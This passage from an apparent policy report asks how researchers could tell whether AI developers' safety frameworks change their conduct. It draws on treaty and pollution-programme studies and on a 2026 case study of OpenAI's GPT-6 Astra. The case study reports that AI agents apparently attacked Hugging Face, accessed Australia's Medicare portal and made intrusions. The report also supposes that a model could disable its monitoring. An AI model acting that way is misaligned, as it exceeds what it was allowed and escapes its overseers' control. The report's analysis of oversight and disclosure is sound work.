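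Developers can easily guard against some of this. In one set of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that the company had not used to produce training data. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI also clarified which of its behavior tests it had built after training the model. Both steps help readers judge whether a good result would carry over to situations the model was not trained for.

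Independent testers could keep some scenarios private and reuse them on each new model, so that results stay comparable over time. They could also add scenarios that no developer has seen. Private tests are harder for outsiders to check, so a second group of testers should have access to them. Scenarios built from past incidents may still miss new kinds of failure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI calls finding such failures an "urgent and open technical question".

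## How could a study show that a framework caused a change?

Research on treaties and industry programmes offers several methods for estimating what a developer would have done without its framework, but good researchers have applied these methods to the same data and reached opposite conclusions.

### Putting a number on the difference

In *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000), Helm and Sprinz devised a score, now known as the Oslo-Potsdam solution, that measures the share of the possible improvement a treaty achieved.

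Company B, the hypothetical developer that tests 70% of its releases, scores 62.5% if it would otherwise have tested 20%. If it would have tested 50% anyway, the score is

(70 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 40%

A researcher who is unsure which counterfactual is right should report the whole range from 40% to 62.5%.

Helm and Sprinz also calculate how much the score changes when actual performance changes by one percentage point. This is 1 divided by the gap between the best level and the counterfactual. In the example, the score changes by 1.25 points if the developer would have tested 20% anyway, and by 2 points if it would have tested 50%. If it would have tested 95%, the score changes by 20 points, so a tiny error in counting tests would greatly distort the result. The score is therefore least reliable for developers that would have tested the most anyway.

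Helm and Sprinz applied the formula to Europe's acid rain treaties. One protocol required countries to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% between 1980 and 1993, and another required them to return nitrogen oxide emissions to 1987 levels by 1994. The table gives the cuts for all the countries they studied, including some that had not signed.

| | Sulphur dioxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|
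| Estimated cut without the treaty | 41% | 11% |
| Actual cut | 49% | 14% |
| Best achievable cut | 62% | 21% |
| Score (from unrounded figures) | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 49% between 1980 and 1993. Helm and Sprinz estimated that they would have fallen by 41% without any treaty, and attributed the other eight percentage points, about a sixth of the cut, to the treaty. Comparing 1993 with 1980 alone would have credited the treaty with the whole cut. Compliance would also have been poor evidence of an effect, because the treaty's target was only a 30% cut.

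The 41% came from interviews. Research teams in ten countries questioned senior experts from government, environmental groups and universities, and a specialist on the treaty made separate estimates for every country. Helm and Sprinz averaged the answers that differed. For nitrogen oxides they had only the specialist's estimates, and they advise more caution about those results.

A study of frameworks could do something similar by separately asking current staff, former staff, competitors and officials what a developer would have done without its framework. Current staff may want to show that their framework matters, while a competitor may want to say that it changed nothing. Averaging the answers reduces these biases only if the groups err in different directions.

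Estimating the top of the scale is difficult too. Helm and Sprinz calculated what the countries would do if they acted as one, rather than using the treaty's own target, which the parties might have made easy. A country acting alone cuts pollution until the next cut costs more than the damage it avoids at home, whereas countries acting as one would also count damage abroad. Developers face a similar gap, since most victims of a catastrophe would be neither their customers nor their shareholders.

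This calculation requires a guess about how fast damage grows with pollution. Helm and Sprinz assumed each extra unit does more damage than the last. When they instead assumed every unit does the same damage, the sulphur score fell from 0.39 to 0.24 and the nitrogen score from 0.31 to 0.11. The choice of assumption would probably matter even more for AI, because nobody can say how much a given safeguard reduces the risk of catastrophe.

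Young objected that the Oslo-Potsdam method assumes no cooperation at all without a treaty and so exaggerates what the treaty achieved. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003), replied that the method does not require this assumption. They cited experiments in which people can keep a sum of money or invest it for the group. If people cared only about their own material gain, they would invest nothing, but in single-round games they invest 40 to 60% on average.

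Both sides give a reason not to assume that AI developers would do nothing about safety without frameworks. Developers would still have worried employees and nervous customers, and they could still copy competitors. Young's other objection, that the score leaves out learning and side effects, is harder to answer, and a study that uses the score should report those separately.

### Do treaties constrain or screen?

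Developers that write frameworks may already be more careful than those that don't. A long dispute over a clause in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty shows how hard it is to account for this difference.

A country that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions, for example by stopping an importer from buying the dollars it owes a foreign supplier. It cannot formally withdraw its acceptance, but the IMF does not directly reward countries for signing or punish them for staying out.

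The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had signed imposed restrictions in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26%. Countries that had not signed imposed them in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76%. If signing caused the whole difference, it reduced the frequency of restrictions by 50 percentage points.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, controlled for measurable differences between the countries, such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans. She still found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Her explanation was that governments try harder to keep their payments open after making a public legal promise, because they would lose credibility with investors if they broke it.

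von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data and noticed when the change happened. In roughly the four years before signing, the share of countries with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF usually encouraged a country to remove its restrictions first and urged it to sign afterwards. Countries that would eventually sign were also less likely to have restrictions long before they did so than countries that never signed.

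von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. Doctors could not tell whether a difference in health came from the drug or from whatever led people to choose it. A researcher can correct for differences that appear in the data, but not easily for a government's private enthusiasm for open markets, which could lead it both to sign and to avoid restrictions.

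She addressed this by estimating the decision to sign together with the later decision to restrict, allowing the unmeasured influences on the two to be correlated. For signatories, the correlation was −0.53, meaning that unmeasured factors that made a country more likely to sign also made it less likely to impose restrictions. She concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

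Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, put von Stein's estimate of the effect at 13 percentage points and dispute her conclusion. They argue that a treaty may attract governments that already intend to comply and also hold them to their promise in a crisis, when they would otherwise have stopped complying. Improvement before signing may also be part of the treaty's effect, if governments improved their policies because they planned to sign. Von Stein had considered this and found it less likely, partly because restrictions gradually increased again a few years after signing.

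Much of the disagreement was about ordinary modelling choices, such as how to account for the time since a country's last restriction. When Simmons and Hopkins reran von Stein's model without its correction for selection, the estimated effect on countries with recent restrictions rose by only about four points.

They then tried matching, which pairs each signatory with a very similar country that did not sign. There were 66 signatories and 1,634 possible comparison periods, but most of the comparisons were useless because the average estimated chance of signing was 43% among the signatories and only 2% in the comparison group. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the signatories. In the year after signing, these signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than their matches (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

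That is evidence of a real effect, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The evidence also applies to unusual signatories, which, unlike the typical signatory, had mostly not changed their policies in advance. In one matched sample, the share with restrictions fell only from 70.5% to 65.9% before signing.

Matching also cannot correct for differences that researchers have not measured. *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018) describes an American voting study in which a matched comparison appeared to show that putting people's phone numbers on a list, without calling them, changed turnout by 5.6%. Being on the list could not have affected turnout, so the two groups must have differed in some way the researchers had missed.

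Braumoeller and colleagues reanalysed the IMF data with a method that allows for unmeasured differences and makes looser assumptions. They concluded that both sides were right, because signing both screened countries and constrained them. The constraint was smaller than Simmons had first estimated but lasted longer.

This progress took eighteen years and thousands of observations, whereas a study of frameworks would have only about twenty companies to compare. There is also no dataset on how much their chief executives worry about biological weapons.

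A researcher could test whether companies with frameworks also improved on something the frameworks do not cover, such as correcting billing errors. If they improved just as much there, better general management would be a more plausible cause of the safety improvements than the frameworks.

### Evidence from voluntary industry programmes

Voluntary pollution programmes are a closer parallel than treaties, because their participants are companies. In the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster, the US chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes for its members. For years, the programme required no outside audits and had no explicit penalties.

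Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the effect of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the emissions that US plants must report to the government to compare members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, and found that members were improving more slowly. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

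These results make it hard to argue that the codes were reducing pollution, though they do not prove that the codes themselves made plants dirtier. One plausible explanation is that weaker performers could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what the codes required.

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency launched its 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies reached the final target a year early. But the 1988 baseline let them count cuts they had made before the programme existed, and the law already required two of the chemicals to be phased out because they damaged the ozone layer.

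Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon, in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), compared participants with non-participants in the chemical industry, corrected for self-selection, and found that the programme had reduced releases. But when Martina Vidovic and Khanna accounted for the existing downward trend in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (2007), they found no reduction that they could attribute to participation. The programme met its target whichever study is right, so meeting the target is weak evidence that the programme worked.

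The evidence is more encouraging for ISO 14001, an international standard that requires a company to set up an environmental management system and have an outside auditor certify it. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 US facilities in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005). Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers allowed for past emissions, past compliance with the law, and the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to join.

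The clearest difference between Responsible Care in those years and ISO 14001 is that ISO 14001 required an outside audit. A benefit from auditing would fit the other evidence, but comparing a few programmes cannot isolate the effect of one feature. Chemical companies adopted Responsible Care as part of their trade association membership, whereas facilities had to seek ISO certification, so the participants may have differed in motivation. Numerical targets evidently did not guarantee an effect, since 33/50 had them.

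All these studies also relied on emissions reports that the law required from participants and non-participants alike every year, so researchers could measure both groups in the same way. AI researchers lack comparable reports. A law that made every large AI developer report which tests it ran before each release would do more for research on frameworks than a better statistical method would.

### Which designs suit a dozen developers?

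The simplest design compares a developer's conduct before and after it adopted a framework. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough ways to estimate what would have happened without an agreement, which are to assume that conditions stayed as they were when the parties signed or that the earlier trend continued. Suppose a developer tested 20%, 30% and 40% of its releases in the three years before its framework and 70% in the year after. The first method gives an improvement of 30 percentage points. The second gives 20, because the trend would have reached 50% anyway.

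The trend is usually the better choice, because testing was becoming more common across the industry. But neither method can separate the framework's effect from the effects of other events at the same time. For the frameworks published around the Paris summit, for example, any effect of government pressure at the summit would look like an effect of the frameworks.

Including companies without frameworks helps separate the effect of frameworks from that of events that affect every company. Suppose developers with frameworks go from testing 40% of their releases to testing 70%, while developers without them go from 20% to 35%. The increases are 30 and 15 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the frameworks is the difference, 15 points. This assumes that, without frameworks, both groups would have improved by the same number of points.

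Imitation undermines that assumption. If 10 of the other companies' 15 points came from copying practices in the published frameworks, the general trend was only 5 points, and the frameworks raised testing among adopters by 25 points. The comparison understates their effect because they also raised testing at companies that never adopted one. Helm and Sprinz avoided part of this problem by scoring all the countries in the region, including non-signatories, but they could do so only because experts had given them a counterfactual.

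Having few developers to compare makes an effect hard to show, even when they don't imitate each other. If one of eight similar developers adopts a framework and then improves more than the other seven, it had a one in eight chance of doing so even if the framework had no effect. Few scientists would accept that as firm evidence, and it is about the strongest result possible with eight developers and only one adopter.

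Researchers could make a more specific comparison within one company, between its safeguards before and after a model crosses a threshold in its framework. A developer that is simply becoming more cautious as its models improve should add safeguards gradually. If the framework matters, safeguards should increase abruptly when a model crosses the threshold, mainly the ones the framework requires at that threshold.

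The weakness is that the developer decides when to announce that a threshold has been crossed. It may wait until its safeguards are ready, much as countries signed Article VIII after they had removed their restrictions. The record would then show full compliance from the first day and no visible effect. A study should therefore record both when evidence of the dangerous ability first appeared and when the developer announced the crossing.

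Process tracing works with a single case. The researcher reconstructs a decision from dated records, such as test results, drafts and messages, and asks how well each possible cause explains them. The more likely a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another, the more strongly it supports the first.

For example, a researcher may start with even odds that a framework caused a pause. A press release that cites the framework is perhaps 90% likely if the framework caused the pause and 60% likely if it did not, because companies like to cite their own policies. Finding one raises the odds to 90:60, or a 60% probability that the framework was the cause. There might be only a 20% chance of finding a message in which a manager wants to continue but admits that the framework forbids it, even if the framework was the cause, since people do not always write such things down. But if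 the chance would be 2% otherwise, finding the message would raise the probability from 50% to 91%.

The percentages here are invented, and in practice researchers would disagree about them. Helm and Sprinz criticise process tracing for depending too much on the individual researcher. This problem would be smaller if researchers wrote down what each explanation predicts before they saw the records, and if two of them judged the evidence independently.

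Because there are so few developers, process tracing at threshold crossings is probably the most promising design. It can show whether a framework changed an important decision, though it cannot estimate an average effect across the industry. Comparisons between companies are still useful for checking whether the same change was happening at all of them.

### OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI publicly went through such a crossing in August and September 2026. Its Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cyberattack ability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the level below, "High".

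| Date | What OpenAI did | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident, before 7 August | Stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The incident |
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, and monitored all uses of Astra as an agent | It could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level |
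| Announced 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold | Both the incident and the evidence about Astra |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and limited access to its strongest cyber tools | More evidence and further evaluations |
| 3 September | Released Astra broadly with stronger protections | The protections were in place |

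The steps before 7 August cannot be credited to the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes them to the incident, and they covered other advanced models as well as Astra.

The pause on 7 August is a better candidate for a change caused by the framework. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of evaluations, and announced the restrictions the next day. It acted on the more cautious ground that it could not rule out the danger, 25 days before it declared the threshold crossed on 1 September. A study that looked only for changes from 1 September onward would have missed this response.

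However, OpenAI had been defining stronger security requirements for its research since the incident, so many of the new controls were probably in preparation already, which would also explain the speed. The framework may have determined which work had to stop that week but had less influence on the choice of controls.

OpenAI now requires the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to every other use of the model with tools, and it dates this extension to the Critical finding of 7 August. The general rule would cover Astra even if the model were only at the High level, so only the extension is a plausible effect of the finding. A researcher who credited the framework with the whole monitoring system would considerably overstate its influence.

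The two-week pause in training is much weaker evidence. It applied to OpenAI's latest models, and the company gave two causes for it without separating them. OpenAI also did not say when the pause began. If it began before the first worrying results about Astra, those results could not have caused it.

OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Where the company did more than its framework required, something else must have contributed. The framework may still have helped, for instance by giving staff an agreed term for the danger, but that is a weaker influence than a rule that forces a decision.

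The framework did not stop the release of Astra, which came out 27 days after the first announcement, but OpenAI states that a model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development and before release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring among the new restrictions. To find out whether these restrictions delayed the release, a researcher would need the release date planned before 6 August and an estimate of how much delay the incident alone would have caused. If Astra had been due on 20 August and work after the incident would have delayed it until 30 August even without the framework, the framework could account for at most four of the 14 days of delay.

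### What would show that the framework drove the decisions?

California's law is another rival explanation, besides the incident. The state can fine a developer for violating its own framework, so the company's lawyers may have insisted on restrictions that its managers would otherwise have skipped. The framework would then have mattered mainly because the law enforced it. There is some evidence that OpenAI did not need this pressure. OpenAI says that in June 2025, before California passed the law, it set out stronger safeguards and further tests as its models approached the High threshold for biology. However, it could have foreseen some regulation at that point.

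Publicity is another possible motive, because a company that calls its own model critically dangerous appears responsible and also advertises how powerful the model is. But a company that only wanted attention would have little reason to accept safeguards that could hinder legitimate work and that take up computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. By OpenAI's own estimate, monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

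The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the company acted out of fear of the model. Any sensible company that discovered dangerous abilities in a model might isolate it and watch it closely, even without a written policy. Internal records could help researchers tell whether the company acted because of that fear or because of its framework.

| Rival explanation | Evidence for the framework | Evidence for the rival |
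|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face incident | Plans drawn up after the incident let some Astra work continue, and managers stopped it because of the Critical finding | Those plans already scheduled the same pauses |
| Fear of the model itself | Managers considered a safeguard unnecessary but added it because the text required it | Staff chose the safeguards from a threat analysis and checked the framework afterwards |
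| Law | Managers applied the framework before lawyers raised the risk of a fine | Draft plans became stricter only after legal advice |
| Publicity | Costly restrictions that nobody outside would have noticed | Managers chose or timed the restrictions to suit an announcement |

On the public evidence, the framework probably affected the timing and scope of the restrictions specific to Astra. The incident explains the broader changes to research security at least as well as the framework does. This judgement relies almost entirely on the account of OpenAI, which has an interest in describing its decisions as the product of its policies.

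The most useful evidence would be a disagreement inside the company. If everyone at OpenAI wanted to pause the work on 7 August, the framework may have changed nothing that day, however closely they followed it. But if a senior manager argued for continuing and was overruled because of the framework, it almost certainly affected the decision.

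## What can outsiders learn without the developer's cooperation?

The evidence on why OpenAI restricted Astra comes mostly from OpenAI, and most studies of compliance depend just as heavily on what developers publish about themselves. These accounts may be true, but a party can also get a good compliance record by reporting falsely, as happened on a large scale in whaling.

### The missing whales

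A 1946 convention required whaling countries to report the species, sex, length and location of the whales they caught. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and never reported 178,726 of them, about one in three. They relied on formerly secret Soviet industry records and interviews with former whalers and biologists. In the Antarctic, the Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpbacks but killed 48,721.

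In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union had agreed to take no more than 20% of the total Antarctic whale catch limit. For the 1961–62 season, it falsely reported that it had killed 18.5% of the whales taken there, when its true share was 28%. A researcher who had only the official reports would have concluded that the Soviet Union had kept its commitment.

False reports also led to worse rules. Soviet fleets killed many undersized female sperm whales in the North Pacific and reported them as males. The International Whaling Commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift hunting towards females, which the Soviet fleets had already severely depleted. A developer that misreported its test results could similarly lead regulators to strengthen the wrong safeguards.

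Inspectors did not prevent any of this. Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets but mostly helped them meet production targets. Countries argued about international observers for about 17 years before introducing them in 1972. The Soviet Union and Japan then carried observers from each other's country on their ships. Some of the Japanese observers knew about illegal Soviet catches and kept quiet, while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat.

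Outsiders had plenty of clues that the Soviet Union was misreporting its catches. It doubled its Antarctic fleets from two to four while its agreed share stayed the same. Humpback numbers collapsed so quickly that whaling stations in eastern Australia and New Zealand had to close. Soviet whalers returned two tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, but reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Three scientists the Commission had asked to assess whale numbers left out most of the Soviet figures because they found them so odd.

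But nobody made a formal accusation. The Commission had a procedure for countries to report their own violations but none for reporting anyone else's, and Norwegians who suspected cheating feared that the Soviet Union would leave if they said so. The truth became public in 1994, seven years after Soviet whaling ended. Outside evidence is therefore of limited use unless someone is entitled and willing to act on it.

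In *Stretching the truth*, Clapham and Ivashchenko used the corrected Soviet records to check Japan's, comparing the lengths of sperm whales that the two countries caught in the Southern Hemisphere. Before 1972, one Soviet fleet killed 5,536 females, of which only 153 were long enough to be legal. PBS's *Study suggests Japan falsified whale hunting data during the 1960s* reports that during part of August 1969, Japan claimed 30 times as many legal-sized females as a Soviet fleet hunting in the same area. Luck or skill is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

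Researchers could compare AI developers in the same way. If two companies gave similar models similar work, and one reported dozens of containment failures while the other reported none, the second company's record would deserve a closer look, though it might be accurate if that company had better safeguards. Clapham and Ivashchenko could draw a firmer conclusion because they knew one of their two sets of figures was true.

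Self-reports can also be candid. In 1995, five countries, including Russia and Poland, told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that they were not complying with it. The procedure that followed, which Raustiala describes as non-confrontational, led to plans for bringing them back into compliance. The five countries also depended on an international fund for help with the costs. A developer that reports a breach of its own framework in California may be fined, so it has less reason to be candid.

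### Measuring the rain

European governments had a better source of information about acid rain. In the late 1970s they set up a shared monitoring programme, EMEP, which measures pollutants in air and rain at stations across the continent. National institutes run the stations using common methods, and a coordinating laboratory in Norway checks their work by sending them samples to analyse. Modelling centres in Norway and Moscow used weather data to estimate how much of the pollution falling on each country came from each of the others.

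This gave the parties data that both sides of the Cold War could trust. A government could understate its power stations' emissions, but its neighbours could still measure the pollution that fell on them. If it reported a 30% cut and the rain downwind stayed as acidic as before, other governments had reason to ask why.

EMEP still relied partly on self-reporting. A station can measure the sulphur in rain but not where it came from, and the models that traced it back used emissions figures supplied by governments. Large lies were easier to detect from the measurements than small ones. The measurements were also more direct evidence of pollution levels than of compliance, because pollution at one station can fall when the wind changes.

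No comparable network exists for AI, partly because the risk of a catastrophe can't be measured by sampling the air. The nearest equivalent would be a group of independent laboratories that ran the same tests on every developer's released models, checked one another's results, and did not depend on any one developer for funding. Such a network could show governments whether safeguards were getting stronger across the industry, but not what happened inside the companies.

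### Evidence the developer does not control

| Source | Bears mainly on | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of released products | Conduct and risk | How hard is it to get past the model's filters? |
| Dated public records | Compliance | Did the company publish its safety report by release day? |
| Victims' reports | Conduct and risk | Did a model break into someone else's system? |
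| Staff disclosures | Compliance, and the reasons for conduct | Did managers skip a test that the framework required? |
| Journalism | Any of the three, depending on the reporter's sources | Did a launch date cut safety testing short? |
| Official inquiries | All three, if investigators can demand records | What did managers know, and when? |

Anyone with access to a released model can test it, and others can repeat the test. A successful attack on the model's safeguards is evidence about risk, but it doesn't necessarily show that the developer broke its commitment. If the framework promises only "sufficient" safeguards, people can still disagree about whether the safeguards met that standard.

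Outsiders can sometimes measure a system's performance well even when its method is secret. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its method is a trade secret, but the news organisation ProPublica showed that it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants as high-risk as it was white defendants. Reporters could show this because they could compare the program's predictions with what defendants later did. Outsiders can't test a prediction that a model's safeguards will prevent a catastrophe in the same way, because there is no such series of outcomes to compare it with.

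Dated records are the best evidence of whether a developer kept a promise to publish something. Outsiders know from them that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, and that Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it first applied the standard. They are much weaker evidence of whether a developer kept other promises, such as to test a model, because a report published on time could still describe a badly run test.

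Victims of an attack have their own records and reasons to investigate, so they can often establish that it happened, though not always whose model was responsible. Medical devices have a public database of harmful events, and manufacturers have a legal duty to report them. Without something similar for AI, a researcher will hear mostly from victims who have the expertise to recognise an attack by an AI model and are willing to admit that it succeeded.

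Employees can know things that no outside test would find. The Soviet whaling industry kept accurate figures for its own use, and a secret 1961 report estimated that 60% of the whales its Antarctic fleets killed were caught illegally. Biologists and whalers could have exposed the fraud, but disclosing such records was a crime. Captain Alexey Solyanik, who commanded a fleet, only hinted to one of the Commission's scientists that they "should not waste too much time" on the Soviet data.

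Solyanik's career also shows that public exposure can be selective. In 1965 he fell from favour in a public scandal over his tyrannical treatment of his crews, but according to Ivashchenko and Clapham, nobody mentioned the enormous illegal catches he had overseen. The story of a cruel captain had obvious victims and a villain, while few Soviet readers would have cared about the whales. Journalists covering AI companies may likewise hear more about feuds between executives than about a quietly dropped test. Reports on testing, such as the Washington Post's account of OpenAI's rushed week of tests on GPT-4o, usually depend on a few insiders who saw only part of what happened.

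Official inquiries can correct for this if investigators can demand documents. After the Texas City explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board could count earlier releases of flammable material that BP's injury rates had not reflected. The three scientists who studied whale numbers could not demand documents, so they could only discard figures they did not believe. But inquiries tend to begin after a serious accident, and they can provide excellent evidence about the company involved but little about how common its failings are.

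### How three incidents came to light

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and coverage in Fortune. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research later investigated the agents' behaviour from inside OpenAI.

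OpenAI had nothing to disclose for a week after the attack ended because it had not yet made the connection. Its early silence therefore reflects a failure of detection more than a lack of candour. Even an honest developer can report only what its monitoring catches, so the quality of that monitoring limits how useful a promise to disclose incidents can be.

OpenAI itself revealed the access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but it told the Australian government only months after the access occurred. A researcher counting known incidents in the meantime would have missed it, and one who read only public announcements might have missed it for longer. OpenAI may have discovered the access late, which would be a weakness in its monitoring, or it may have known and waited, which would be a weakness in its disclosure. To tell which, outsiders need to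 know when the company first learned of the access as well as when it occurred.

In another case, Google confirmed intrusions by a Gemini model after a press report about them. The confirmation is useful evidence that the intrusions happened but poor evidence of openness, because the story was already public. Google may have been planning an announcement, or it may have told only the organisations affected. Outsiders can safely conclude only that Google's public record was incomplete when the report appeared.

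These cases show that voluntary disclosure can be late or incomplete, but three cases are far too few to estimate how much it leaves out. With more incidents, researchers could borrow a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose that developers disclose ten incidents on their own initiative, and that victims and journalists independently find six, three of which are also on the developers' list. The developers disclosed half of the incidents that others found. If they disclosed half of all incidents, the total would be

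10 × 6 / 3 = 20

The two lists together contain 13 different incidents, so another seven would be unknown to the public.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful, because journalists are more likely to report a spectacular break-in and developers are more likely to be forced to announce it. The overlap would then be too large and the estimate of 20 too low. Researchers would also have to leave Google's confirmation off the developers' list, because it followed the press report and counting it would make voluntary disclosure look more complete than it was.

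### What leaves no trace outside

Each of these incidents involved a system outside the company, so someone other than the developer could notice it. If a model disabled its monitoring or sabotaged a research project inside the company, there might be no outside victim. The known incidents therefore overrepresent break-ins relative to internal failures.

Testing by outsiders has the same bias. Charnock and colleagues observe that most independent evaluators have tested models through an external connection, without access to the developer's live internal systems. These evaluators can find out how a model responds to a dangerous request, but they can't easily find out what the developer's own agents have permission to do or whether anyone reads the alarms those agents set off. A company that kept all its promises about its products could therefore break all its promises about internal use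 without product tests detecting it.

The absence of leaks is hard to interpret too. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has broken an important promise, and that such a breach would lead to a leak within a year 30% of the time. If a year passes without a leak, and nobody leaks false stories, the probability of a breach falls only to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 41%

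If staff felt safe enough that 90% of breaches would leak, the same silence would lower the probability of a breach to about 9%. Protecting whistleblowers is therefore useful even when nobody comes forward, because it makes their silence more informative. But the protection has to work in practice, and the relevant staff have to know what the framework requires, because an engineer who has never read it may not recognise a breach.

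### Writing a promise that outsiders can check

Some of these difficulties come from how developers word their commitments. The rules on oil tankers show what different wording can achieve. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, explains that about 400 tons of oil clung to an average tanker's tanks after a delivery. Captains washed it out with seawater and dumped the mixture because this was the cheapest way to get rid of it.

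One set of rules limited the oil a captain could dump far from the coast to 60 litres per mile and 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity per voyage. For a tanker that carried 100,000 tons, the second limit was less than seven tons, so a captain who obeyed it would keep some 98% of the leftover oil out of the sea.

To catch a breach of the 60-litre limit, a patrol had to find the ship while it was discharging, and then only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute. The limit for the whole voyage was somewhat easier to check. If a tanker arrived to load cargo with perfectly clean tanks, inspectors could assume that it had dumped too much. But this worked only in oil-exporting countries, and only if their inspectors were willing to look.

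The other rules required equipment such as separate ballast tanks, which an inspector in any port could see. The tanks cost about $5 million per tanker and added $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, whereas careful handling of the leftover oil could save an owner $17,000 per voyage. If cost had determined compliance, owners would have complied better with the discharge limits than with the equipment rules.

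*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) found "dramatically higher" compliance with the equipment rules. The comparison is unusually convincing because both sets of rules gave owners strong financial reasons to cheat, and both applied to the same countries over the same period, so differences between countries or decades cannot explain the result. Visibility contributed to the higher compliance, but so did credible penalties and the permanence of the tanks.

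Developers could apply the same idea to outside testing. A checkable version of OpenAI's promise to use independent evaluators "when available and feasible" might read:

> Before OpenAI offers a new model to customers, an independent evaluator will have at least 15 working days to test the final version. OpenAI will choose the evaluator from a list published six months earlier and will have no ownership stake in the evaluator. On release day, the evaluator will publish the dates it had access, the version it tested and any request for information that OpenAI refused. If no such statement appears that day, OpenAI has broken this commitment.

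Customers can see when the model goes on sale, and the evaluator provides the proof of testing. The last sentence settles in advance how to treat silence, which Wang and colleagues had to decide when they scored the White House commitments. OpenAI could still avoid the rule by calling a new model an update, so the clause would need a definition of "new model" that outsiders can apply, such as any model with its own name on the company's price list.

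This wording has drawbacks. Shipping countries objected that the discharge limits could protect the sea just as well for less money, and OpenAI could similarly object that a fixed 15 days would delay models that pose no danger. The evaluator might also do a poor job, and then OpenAI would comply without making the public safer. Customers also could not be sure they were using the model the evaluator tested, although the evaluator could repeat some tests after release to detect a substitution.

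The clause also covers only models that OpenAI offers to customers. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a rule for that period would have to start from an event other than release. For example, the developer could promise an outside test before its staff first give a model internet access, but outsiders would have no way of knowing when staff did so.

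## What can independent reviewers establish from inside a company?

A reviewer inside a developer could check the access logs to see when staff first gave a new model internet access, and could also find out whether anyone had tested the model by then and who approved the decision. How much the reviewer can learn depends on what they set out to judge and how much control the developer keeps over the review.

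Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. In a compliance review, an independent party checks whether a developer follows its own framework. In an adequacy review, the independent party judges whether the framework and the way the developer carries it out are good enough for the risks.

Checking compliance and judging effectiveness require different skills. Large accounting firms such as KPMG and Deloitte have long experience with compliance reviews and confidential information, but know little about the most advanced AI models. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but had never carried out a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote in 2025. An accountant can confirm that a test report has the right date and signature, but may not notice that the test was too easy. Homewood and colleagues therefore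 suggest that the two kinds of firm work together, though they warn that shared responsibility can make it unclear who is accountable for a mistake.

### Turning a clause into a checklist

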